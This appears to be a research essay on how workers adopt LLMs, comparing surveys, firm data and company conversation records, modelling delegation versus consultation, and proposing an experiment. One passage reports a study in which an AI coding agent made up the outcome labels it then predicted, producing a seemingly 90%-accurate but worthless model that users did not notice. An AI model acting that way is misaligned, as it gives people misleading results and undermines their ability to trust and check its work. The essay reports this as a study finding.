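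The share of workers who use AI can be much higher for an occupation than for any of its tasks, because a worker who uses AI for just one task counts as a user. Suppose a job has five tasks and 30% of workers use AI for each. The occupation's rate is 30% if the same people use it for all five, but 83% if using it for one task is independent of using it for the others.

Real workers are somewhere in between, because some use AI for much more of their work than others do. The task accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker together account for 44%. Adding age, sex, race and education to the task accounts for only 13%. Most of the difference between workers must therefore come from something else, such as their skills, their experience with AI, their beliefs about it or their workplace.

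The survey cannot show whether people delegate or consult, because it asks only whether AI regularly helps with a task. An employee who asks an LLM about the law once a week could give the same answer as one who has it write every letter. Respondents may also overlook AI that is built into other software, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. But their definition of generative AI includes image generators, so some of the reported use doesn't involve LLMs.

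### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asked businesses about AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms that used AI, 57% reported using it in three functions or fewer, and 52% used it in sales and marketing, the most common function.

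Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, mainly for writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. In some firms workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it, and in others the firm had adopted it but workers did not use it in their tasks. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to assist with tasks. Managers gave these answers about their firms, so they do not confirm the augmentation figures from Claude, which are about conversations.

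Other surveys report much higher adoption. TechInformed compared the Census figure of 18% of firms with two others. In Bick and colleagues' November 2025 survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI, and an Atlanta Fed estimate put 78% of the labor force at firms that have adopted AI. Much of the gap can come from what each survey counts. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 210 workers, half of whom use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 70% of workers are at a firm that has, and 35% of workers use it.

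Differences in firm size don't explain the whole gap, though. In the Census data, the firms whose workers used AI employed 41% of all workers. For 41% of all workers to be AI users employed only at those firms, every employee there would have to use AI, which is hard to believe. Some of the gap may arise because the worker survey also covers public employees. But managers are probably also unaware of much of the use, since the German survey found that most AI use at work was informal.

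### Share of use and rate of adoption

Company records reveal what share of conversations concern a task, which is different from the share of workers who use an LLM for it. Bick and colleagues break down the number of conversations about a task in roughly this way:

conversations = workers who do the task × adoption rate × conversations per user

Suppose a phone company knows all three for one week.

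| Task | Workers who do it | LLM users | Adoption rate | Conversations per user | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 800 | 160 | 20% | 10 | **64%** |
| Preparing reports | 100 | 60 | **60%** | 5 | 12% |
| Fixing software | 40 | 10 | 25% | 60 | 24% |

Writing to customers has the lowest adoption rate but accounts for most of the conversations, because so many people do it. Preparing reports has the highest adoption rate but the smallest share of conversations. Only ten people use an LLM to fix software, but each keeps returning with new questions, so the task accounts for twice as many conversations as preparing reports.

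The LLM's developer would see only the conversations, so its records would look the same if only 160 employees wrote to customers and all of them used the LLM. If the company hired another 200 people to write letters and the adoption rate among letter writers stayed the same, the task's share would rise to 69%.

Company records are even less informative about tasks that never appear in them. A task may be missing because LLMs are bad at it, because few people do it, or because the classifier labeled its conversations as something else. In the worker survey, zero adoption means that people said they do the task without AI, as with driving trucks or preparing treatment areas for patients. Bick and colleagues list only tasks with at least 20 responses, but if 20 people do a task and none uses AI, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

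### Letters that count as editing

Conversations are also hard to match to tasks correctly, because O\*NET tasks often combine an activity with its purpose in a particular job. If an economics professor asks an LLM to analyze data for a paper, the correct O\*NET activity is researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier given only the conversation may label the request as data analysis, which O\*NET does not list for economics professors. When the complaints employee asks for a shorter version of a letter, the classifier may likewise label the request as editing.

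Bick and colleagues found signs of this in records from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. They compared how AI use was distributed across 332 activities in each source. For the survey, they counted each worker who used AI for a task once, however often they used it. The table shows the activity with the most AI use in each source.

| Activity | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey | Workers whose occupation includes it |
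|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | **4.1%** | 43.0% |

Editing accounts for 15% of ChatGPT messages, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Far more people than that edit at work, usually as part of another task, such as preparing a report. By contrast, a third of the people who direct an organization's operations use AI for it, but this use hardly appears in company records, because a manager who wants help with a plan or a memo doesn't describe the request as directing operations.

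The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the company records, compared with 22% in the survey. The correlations between the survey and the company records are 0.10 to 0.34, and those among the three companies are below 0.4. These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a few very large activities dominate them. Rank correlations are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and each company and 0.62 to 0.69 among the companies. The sources therefore agree more on which activities are common than on how common they are. The Claude data in this comparison also date from March 2025.

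The survey has limits too. It counts someone who uses AI for a task every hour the same as someone who uses it once a week, and a task description like "directing operations" gives very little information about what the AI did. Bick and colleagues suggest that company records would fit better into a list of basic activities such as writing and searching. That list would be enough to test whether people use LLMs more where answers are easy to check, but not to compare occupations, because almost every occupation involves writing.

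The same problem makes it risky to infer people's jobs from their conversations. When Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their use of Claude, managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for other things. But the gap could be large even if managers used Claude only for their jobs, because the classifier may file a manager's budget under finance and their memo under editing.

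In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analyzed over 800,000 work messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations who had told OpenAI their role. They classified 61.5% of the messages as generic work that many occupations share, such as writing e-mails. Another 21.8% concerned tasks typical of the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks typical of a different one. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% were therefore about another occupation's work. Among customer-experience workers, that share was 77%.

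These figures seem to support Cunningham's prediction that people use LLMs more for tasks outside their own field, but they depend on how well O\*NET describes each job. If troubleshooting a customer's app has become a normal part of customer service but O\*NET still lists it as an engineering task, a customer service worker who asks ChatGPT about it will appear to be working outside their field.

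## Do the predictions match what workers do?

The uncertainty models lead to five predictions about how people use LLMs at work. For each prediction, the right-hand column describes a pattern that would count as evidence against it.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People use LLMs more for tasks they know less about, if the knowledge is public | Experts and beginners use them equally for the same well-documented task |
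| People use LLMs less where context matters | Use stays the same when the LLM gets the missing records |
| People delegate when stakes are low and context matters little, and otherwise consult | Raising the stakes leaves the share of delegated work unchanged |
| Colleagues doing the same task differ in use because they know different things | The differences remain after everyone learns the same things |
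| Better models turn consultation into delegation | Consultation on a given task stays as common as models improve |

Nobody appears to have run any of these tests in full. Most studies compare use across tasks or workers. Such a comparison can be evidence about uncertainty only if the researcher has some measure of how uncertain each task is.

### Measuring uncertainty about a task

One option is to give the same letters to several experienced employees and see how much their offers differ. A wide spread suggests that the best offer isn't obvious, but a narrow one may only mean that everyone makes the same mistake. If five employees copy an old template and offer $100 when the best offer is $180, their offers are identical, yet each has a squared miss of 0.64. Comparing employees' past results, such as their average cost per complaint, has a different flaw, because those results also vary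 with speed, luck and which letters each person got.

O\*NET already asks workers in most occupations to rate how free they are to make decisions without supervision and how serious the result of a mistake would be. The first rating measures authority rather than uncertainty. An employee allowed to offer any refund up to $500 may know exactly which one to offer, while another who has to follow a script may not know whether it is right. The second rating measures the stakes, A, but not how likely a mistake is. Both ratings also describe whole occupations, so logging a complaint gets the same score as answering one.

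Returns to experience are a better fit for the target model. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, practice eventually adds A times x₀ to a beginner's output, which came to $30 in the earlier example. Economists could estimate this from how fast output or pay rises with years in a job. But pay also rises with seniority, and doubling the stakes doubles the return even if nobody is more uncertain. The measure also misses anything that practice cannot teach, like which subject line will get customers to open an e-mail. It doesn't distinguish knowledge that an LLM could supply from knowledge of one employer's private systems.

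Entropy is easy to calculate from a company's records, but it can overstate the uncertainty an employee faces. In the earlier example, four equally common responses gave 2 bits. Yet if the type of contract always determines the response, an employee who can see the contract faces no uncertainty. The relevant figure is the entropy that remains after the employee has read the file, and calculating it requires data on what the employee knew at the time.

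None of these measures covers the LLM. The delegation rule depends on the gap between v_H and v_M, so a researcher would also have to give the LLM the same letters, with and without the customer's file, and compare its offers with the best ones.

### Use and the worker's own knowledge

In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) make the most detailed attempt to link task traits to LLM use. They used Anthropic's data on four million Claude conversations, which covered 3,514 O\*NET tasks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google LLM, score every task from 1 to 10 on 35 traits, including how predictable its outcomes are, how much independence it allows and how serious errors would be. They then compared how tasks ranked on each trait with how they ranked by share of conversations.

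Use correlated most strongly with the need to generate ideas (rank correlation 0.173), followed by information processing (0.157) and originality (0.151). The strongest negative correlations were with predictable outcomes (−0.135) and frequent repetition (−0.131). Traits involving social skill had almost no relationship with use.

Predictability is the closest of these to uncertainty. Less predictable tasks tend to have a larger share of conversations, as predicted, but the relationship is very weak. Of two tasks picked at random, the less predictable one would have the larger share only about 55% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups. "Dynamic problem solving" contained 60% of the tasks and about 70% of the conversations, after correcting a misplaced decimal point in the group averages. Even that difference comes mostly from a few heavily used tasks,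 since the top 5% of all tasks accounted for 59% of conversations.

The study's design would have made even a stronger correlation hard to interpret. The data include only tasks that people had already brought to Claude, and they record shares of conversations, not adoption rates. The scores for mental effort, complexity and decision-making were so highly correlated (all above 0.75) that the study cannot show which of them matters. One of the five traits in the "routine" score is how easily a task could be automated, which comes close to assuming what the study is testing.

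The scores also depend on the LLM that produced them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading LLMs rate the same tasks for exposure using the same instructions. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Another LLM might therefore have ranked the 35 traits differently.

*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a survey of people who use Microsoft's Copilot at work, suggests the opposite. Employees found the tool most helpful for structured, text-based tasks, and scientists saw limited benefit for complex research feedback. Both findings can be true, since a user might ask an LLM many open-ended questions because each answer requires several follow-ups, and still find it most useful for tidying up meeting minutes.

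Comparing people who do the same task with the same LLM avoids most of these problems. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will quit. All used the same AI agent, which can write and run code by itself. Based on how they described their own data-science skills, eight were experts and 12 were novices. Ten of the novices left the implementation to the agent, compared with three of the experts. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

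The agent was not good at this task. The data did not record who had quit, so when someone just pasted in the instructions, the agent made up who had quit from the same figures it then used for its predictions. The resulting model seemed over 90% accurate but was worthless. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of the 11, including four experts, noticed it.

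The novices delegated more, as predicted, but not because the agent was reliably better than they were. They could not judge its work. One novice, a designer, finished the whole assignment with two prompts and afterwards could not explain how the model worked. She or he said, "as I don't know ... I will let AI do it." Expertise was also not randomly assigned. Data scientists write code faster than designers and may enjoy it more, so the gap in delegation could reflect time or taste as well as knowledge.

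Interviews suggest that people use LLMs outside their own field, though they disagree about whether this is wise. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which covers small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, one partner in a supply firm used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field they barely knew, and felt they had contributed more than many people with experience in it. A trainer in the power sector advised against this because people cannot check output outside their own expertise. The older workers in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) asked ChatGPT about unfamiliar fields but judged its answers against their own experience.

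The trainer's objection points to a conflict within the theory, because knowing less about a task makes an LLM's answer more valuable but also harder to check. Workers who know less should therefore use LLMs more, most clearly on tasks where a good result is easier to recognize than to produce. The data-science assignment was nearly the opposite kind of task.

Cunningham's forecasts for particular occupations have had mixed success. He expected contact center workers to be light users, and Bick and colleagues found that 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI, compared with the 61% they estimated from exposure ratings. He expected physicians to be heavy users, but only 4% of people who evaluate the condition of patients or clients use generative AI for that task, and 5% of those who prescribe treatments use it for prescribing. These figures also cover nurses and other staff,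 and a doctor who looks up a drug interaction might report it under a different task.

### Missing context

The same comparison between expected and actual adoption roughly tests the prediction about context. The table shows some of the tasks where the two differ most.

| Task | Adoption expected from exposure | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving personnel or operational problems | 17% | **40%** |
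| Investigating organizational or operational problems | 27% | **50%** |
| Researching laws and precedents | 28% | **50%** |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | **28%** | 8% |
| Notifying others of emergencies or problems | **21%** | 7% |
| Evaluating the condition of patients or clients | **18%** | 4% |

Legal research fits the theory well, because the knowledge is public and few people know much of it. Personnel and operational problems do not seem to fit at all. They depend on facts about one company and its staff, yet people use AI for them about twice as often as their exposure would predict.

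Consultation would explain most of the puzzle. In the two-part model of the complaint, delegation gets worse as more context is missing, but the value of consultation doesn't change, because the employee supplies the context. A manager can ask how other firms handle a dispute over shifts without telling the LLM much about the people involved. The prediction that missing context lowers all use applies only where there is little public knowledge to ask about. The survey doesn't separate delegation from consultation, so it cannot confirm this reading.

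The tasks with unexpectedly low adoption are no easier to interpret. Chatbots could be used less in medical tasks because they lack context such as patient records, but Bick and colleagues suggest privacy rules, regulation and legal liability as reasons. If a hospital banned chatbots, recorded use would be low whether or not its doctors wanted to use them.

People do complain about missing context. In the interviews for *Context Collapse* (2026), one participant described searching for doctors and getting physicists, because physicists also have "doctor" in front of their names. One more word in the prompt would have fixed this. Context such as a salesperson's verbal promise is harder to supply, because the employee first has to realize that it matters. Interviews like these can show that the barrier exists, but they can't measure how much use would rise without it.

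Further evidence comes from agents that do the same job repeatedly, because someone has to write down the method and the context in advance. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, studied "skill files", written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. They started with 3.8 million files published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept about 888,000 that were in English, related to work and not duplicates. Software then measured how similar in meaning each file's description was to each of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the files.

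Computer programmers, software testers and management analysts scored highest, and oral surgeons and podiatrists lowest. Exposure ratings alone accounted for 44% of the variation across occupations. Scores rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid work may depend on judgment that people cannot write down, or that well-paid professionals may be able to write it down but prefer not to. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. A smaller collection of about 53,000 files from another marketplace gave similar results.

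The reversal fits the prediction about context, but the score is a doubtful measure of delegation. If podiatrists published 1,000 files that closely matched their work, with a similarity of 0.8 where a typical file has 0.1, their score would rise by less than 0.001, because it averages over all 888,000 files. Occupations' scores range from 0.04 to 0.19. The score therefore mainly reflects whether an occupation's tasks read like work that GitHub users write about. It also doesn't show who wrote a file or whether anyone uses it. A programmer's file for reviewing contracts counts toward the lawyers' score even if no lawyer has opened it.

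### Stakes and the choice between delegating and consulting

In *Delegating to AI*, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning (2026) surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups, who decide for a whole company whether to delegate work to AI. The startups had 16 employees on average. According to *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, a summary of the paper, founders rated their likelihood of assigning customer-service work to a person working with AI at 74% on average, compared with 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone.

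A theory based on context and stakes would predict that employees and AI cooperate on customer service, since the AI was trained on a great deal of text about refunds and the employee knows the customer. But everyone rated the same kind of work, so the ratings don't show whether founders would choose differently if more money were involved. A founder who simply dislikes leaving customers to a machine would give the same ratings.

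The interview studies cover a wider range of work. Engineers and managers in *Organizing Around AI* had AI help with core tasks whose results they could verify, and they handed over side work such as summarizing, filling in templates and sorting requests. The older workers likewise delegated well-defined tasks that made no use of their experience. In the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses, people checked text more carefully when clients would see it. These findings agree with the prediction, but side work is also usually quick to check and dull, and either could be the real reason workers hand it over.

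People do not always delegate the way they say they do. Before the data-science assignment, Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how involved they usually stay when working with AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then rated how involved each participant actually was. The 12 novices had rated themselves about one point too high on average. Seven overstated their involvement and none understated it. The experts' ratings of themselves were about right on average.

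The novices may have erred partly because the assignment was unlike their normal work. Still, if people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, interviews will make consultation look more common than it is. One designer said they would read a result before accepting it if they had to "present the result to leadership and be responsible for it". This is almost exactly the prediction about stakes, but nobody in the study had to present anything to leadership.

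Records of LLM use could settle the matter if they showed the same worker handling tasks with different stakes. A phone company could compare what an employee does with an LLM's draft when a customer claims $50 and when a customer claims $5,000. The complaints would have to be otherwise similar, because complaints with large claims also tend to be longer and more unusual.

### Differences between colleagues

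In the survey by Bick and colleagues, some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for hardly any. Gaps in knowledge about particular tasks cannot easily explain that pattern. If workers consulted an LLM only when they lacked knowledge, each would use it for some tasks and not for others. One complaints employee would ask about the law, for example, and another about spreadsheets. Such gaps may still explain why the same person uses AI for one task and not another.

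Learning can produce this pattern, because someone who has learned what an LLM is good for can apply that knowledge to all their tasks. Bick and colleagues looked for such learning in three ways. They found that people who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. This difference could also arise without learning, if enthusiasts both start sooner and use AI for more tasks.

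To get around this, Bick and colleagues used the fact that people's tasks differ. For example, two employees might both write letters, but one also prepares reports, for which many people use AI, while the other handles cash, for which almost nobody does. If the one who prepares reports is also more likely to use AI for letters, they may have learned how by using it for reports. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's tasks lead them to use AI for an extra 10% of their other work, they become 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to use it for a given task. Using a similar method, they estimate that people whose tasks led them to use AI at work were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home.

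This method works only if people whose tasks suit AI are not keener on it for other reasons. Bick and colleagues compared workers within broad occupational groups, and people who are keen on AI may have chosen jobs that suit it. Tasks varied too little within detailed occupations for the method to work there. The result could also arise without learning, because an employer who buys an AI subscription for writing reports makes it free to use for letters as well. This explains use at home less easily, and habit or learning seems more likely there.

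The founder study tested beliefs about AI more directly. Colaiacovo and Koning asked founders how often AI could handle customer inquiries as well as a skilled person, then showed them either optimistic or pessimistic information about its performance. According to the summary, the optimistic version raised founders' estimates by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4, compared with the pessimistic version. Because founders were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that people's beliefs about reliability affect delegation, or at least their stated willingness to delegate.

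The same study found that founders with similar beliefs differed widely in their willingness to delegate. This is consistent with the experiment, because changing a founder's belief can have a large effect on willingness even if beliefs explain little of the variation between founders. For example, if each extra point of belief added 0.8 points of willingness, and founders typically differed from the average by 15 points in belief and 30 points in willingness, beliefs would account for (0.8 × 15/30)², or 16%, of the variation in willingness.

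It is unclear what explains the rest. Under the delegation rule, two founders who agree about the AI can still choose differently, because one has better employees or more to lose from an angry customer. The summary also mentions risk tolerance, accountability and management style. Willingness to rely on AI was associated with large differences in how founders described its effects. On average, founders whose companies used AI said they would need 55% more employees without it, but the median was 17%, and about 30% said they would need no additional employees. The average was 91% where AI was a formal part of the company's workflow and 24% where employees used it informally. These are founders' own estimates, and companies that use AI successfully may be more inclined to make it formal.

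### Better models and delegation

Anthropic classifies a conversation as "directive", a category close to delegation, when the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Appel and colleagues report that the share of directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Claude improved during the year, so under the prediction the share should have kept rising. Appel and colleagues consider the underlying trend still upward, but three observations are weak evidence for that, especially when the latest shows a decline.

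The November decline occurred across most kinds of work, so a shift from programming to essays cannot explain it, though users taking simple requests to other products still could. The decline is also hard to reconcile with the theory because Claude's new memory of earlier conversations should have given it more context and made delegation more attractive.

In the target model, however, the LLM has to be better at the right thing. In the earlier complaint example, $100 is at stake and the employee's variance about the law is 0.16. We now assume that missing context adds 0.24 to the LLM's variance and that its knowledge of the law is imperfect.

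| Error variance of the LLM's legal knowledge | Delegation | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $65 | **$67.80** |
| 0.02 | **$73** | $72.20 |

Better legal knowledge in the LLM tips the choice to delegation, because it helps less under consultation, where the employee was already correcting some of the legal errors. But if missing context adds 0.36 instead of 0.24, delegation is worth $63 and consultation $74 even with perfect legal knowledge, and only the customer's file can change that. The prediction should therefore hold for tasks that need little context and fail for many others until the LLM has access to the company's records. A single percentage for all conversations combines both kinds of task.

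The 3.8 million skill files on GitHub in July 2026 show that many people are setting up agents to work without constant help, but not what those people did before. Someone who now has an agent test their code every night may have consulted an LLM about it, run an older program or not tested it at all. Researchers would need to follow the same workers on the same tasks as the models they used changed to observe consultation turning into delegation.

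### Why correlations cannot settle the question

Much of this evidence could not show why people use LLMs for uncertain tasks even if uncertainty were measured perfectly, because those tasks also differ from others in many other ways.

Suppose that people care only about time, and that every minute an LLM saves adds one percentage point to the share of workers who use it. Without the LLM, an unusual letter takes much longer to write than a standard one, so the LLM saves 40 minutes on the unusual letter and 10 on the standard one. A researcher would find that 40% of workers use the LLM for unusual letters and 10% for standard ones, and might conclude that people turn to it when they don't know what to do, even though uncertainty had no effect on their choices.

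Controlling for time by comparing tasks that take equally long would remove most of the effect that the researcher wants to find, since people often take long because they are unsure. For example, an employee may spend 30 of those 40 minutes working out what to offer.

Habit creates a similar problem. Uncertain tasks tend to be in jobs with a lot of other writing and analysis, and people who have learned to use an LLM for one thing use it for others. A manager who drafts every memo with ChatGPT may ask it about a difficult negotiation simply because the window is already open. By contrast, older software often automated much of routine clerical work long ago, leaving little for an LLM to do.

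Comparing experts with beginners does not help much either, because beginners are slower as well as less certain, and both could lead them to delegate more. Delegating may also affect what workers know. If delegating every legal question for a year leaves an employee knowing little law, they will look like someone who delegated because they lacked that knowledge from the start.

### An experiment that could

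The solution is to run an experiment that changes what workers know about a task while keeping the LLM the same. The existing experiments don't change how much people know about the work itself. Biswas and colleagues fixed the accuracy of a simulated AI on each task and tracked what people learned about it. Colaiacovo and Koning changed what founders believed about AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered a trial that randomly varies how much founders in an eight-week program learn about AI and how strongly the program encourages them to use it.

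Researchers could do so with the complaint. Participants would play the employee, who knows what the salesperson promised, and choose how much to offer each customer. A random half would first read a page on the relevant law, and the rest would read an equally long page on an unrelated topic. Everyone would use the same version of the LLM and know how accurate it is. For a random half of the letters in each group, the LLM would also have the customer's file.

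To keep time and effort from affecting the decision, participants would enter only a dollar figure, and every letter would take the same number of minutes however they handled it. They would earn points for a good offer and lose a fixed number of points for working alone, delegating or consulting. With the costs and variances from the earlier complaint example, the target model makes a different prediction for each combination.

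| | LLM lacks the customer's file | LLM has the customer's file |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant reads an irrelevant page** | Consult | Delegate |
| **Participant reads about the law** | Work alone | Delegate |

The left column matters most because it tests the prediction about the worker's own uncertainty. The LLM, the fees and the time are the same in both rows, so if people who have read about the law stop asking the LLM, the reason must be what they now know. If they keep asking at the same rate, the prediction is wrong, at least for this task. Habit cannot explain a difference between the rows, because random assignment would spread frequent LLM users evenly between them.

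The same setup can test the prediction about stakes. If a good offer earns ten times as many points and the fees stay the same, consultation becomes the best choice in all four cells. When participants have read about the law and the LLM lacks the file, consultation beats working alone by only $974 to $970, so a clear result is unlikely there. The test is much more informative when the LLM has the file, because people who delegated at low stakes should switch to consulting.

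Before participants choose, researchers should also ask them for a range that they are 80% sure contains the best offer. Without this check, a null result would be hard to interpret, because participants might have learned nothing from the page on the law. The experiment would need far more people than the 20 in the data-science study. Detecting a drop in consultation from 50% to 40% by the usual standards of evidence would take nearly 400 people in each group if each person made one decision.

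Such an experiment would show whether uncertainty can change people's choices, but not how much it matters in offices, where time and cost also vary. A phone company could measure that in a trial with its own staff. It could give some employees a searchable guide to consumer law, others a set of text templates that speeds up typing without telling them anything new, and the rest nothing, while letting all of them keep the same LLM. If the templates reduced LLM use as much as the guide did, people were probably using the LLM mainly to save time. If the guide reduced legal questions to the LLM while the templates reduced only requests for finished letters, uncertainty would explain the legal questions and saving time would explain the letters.
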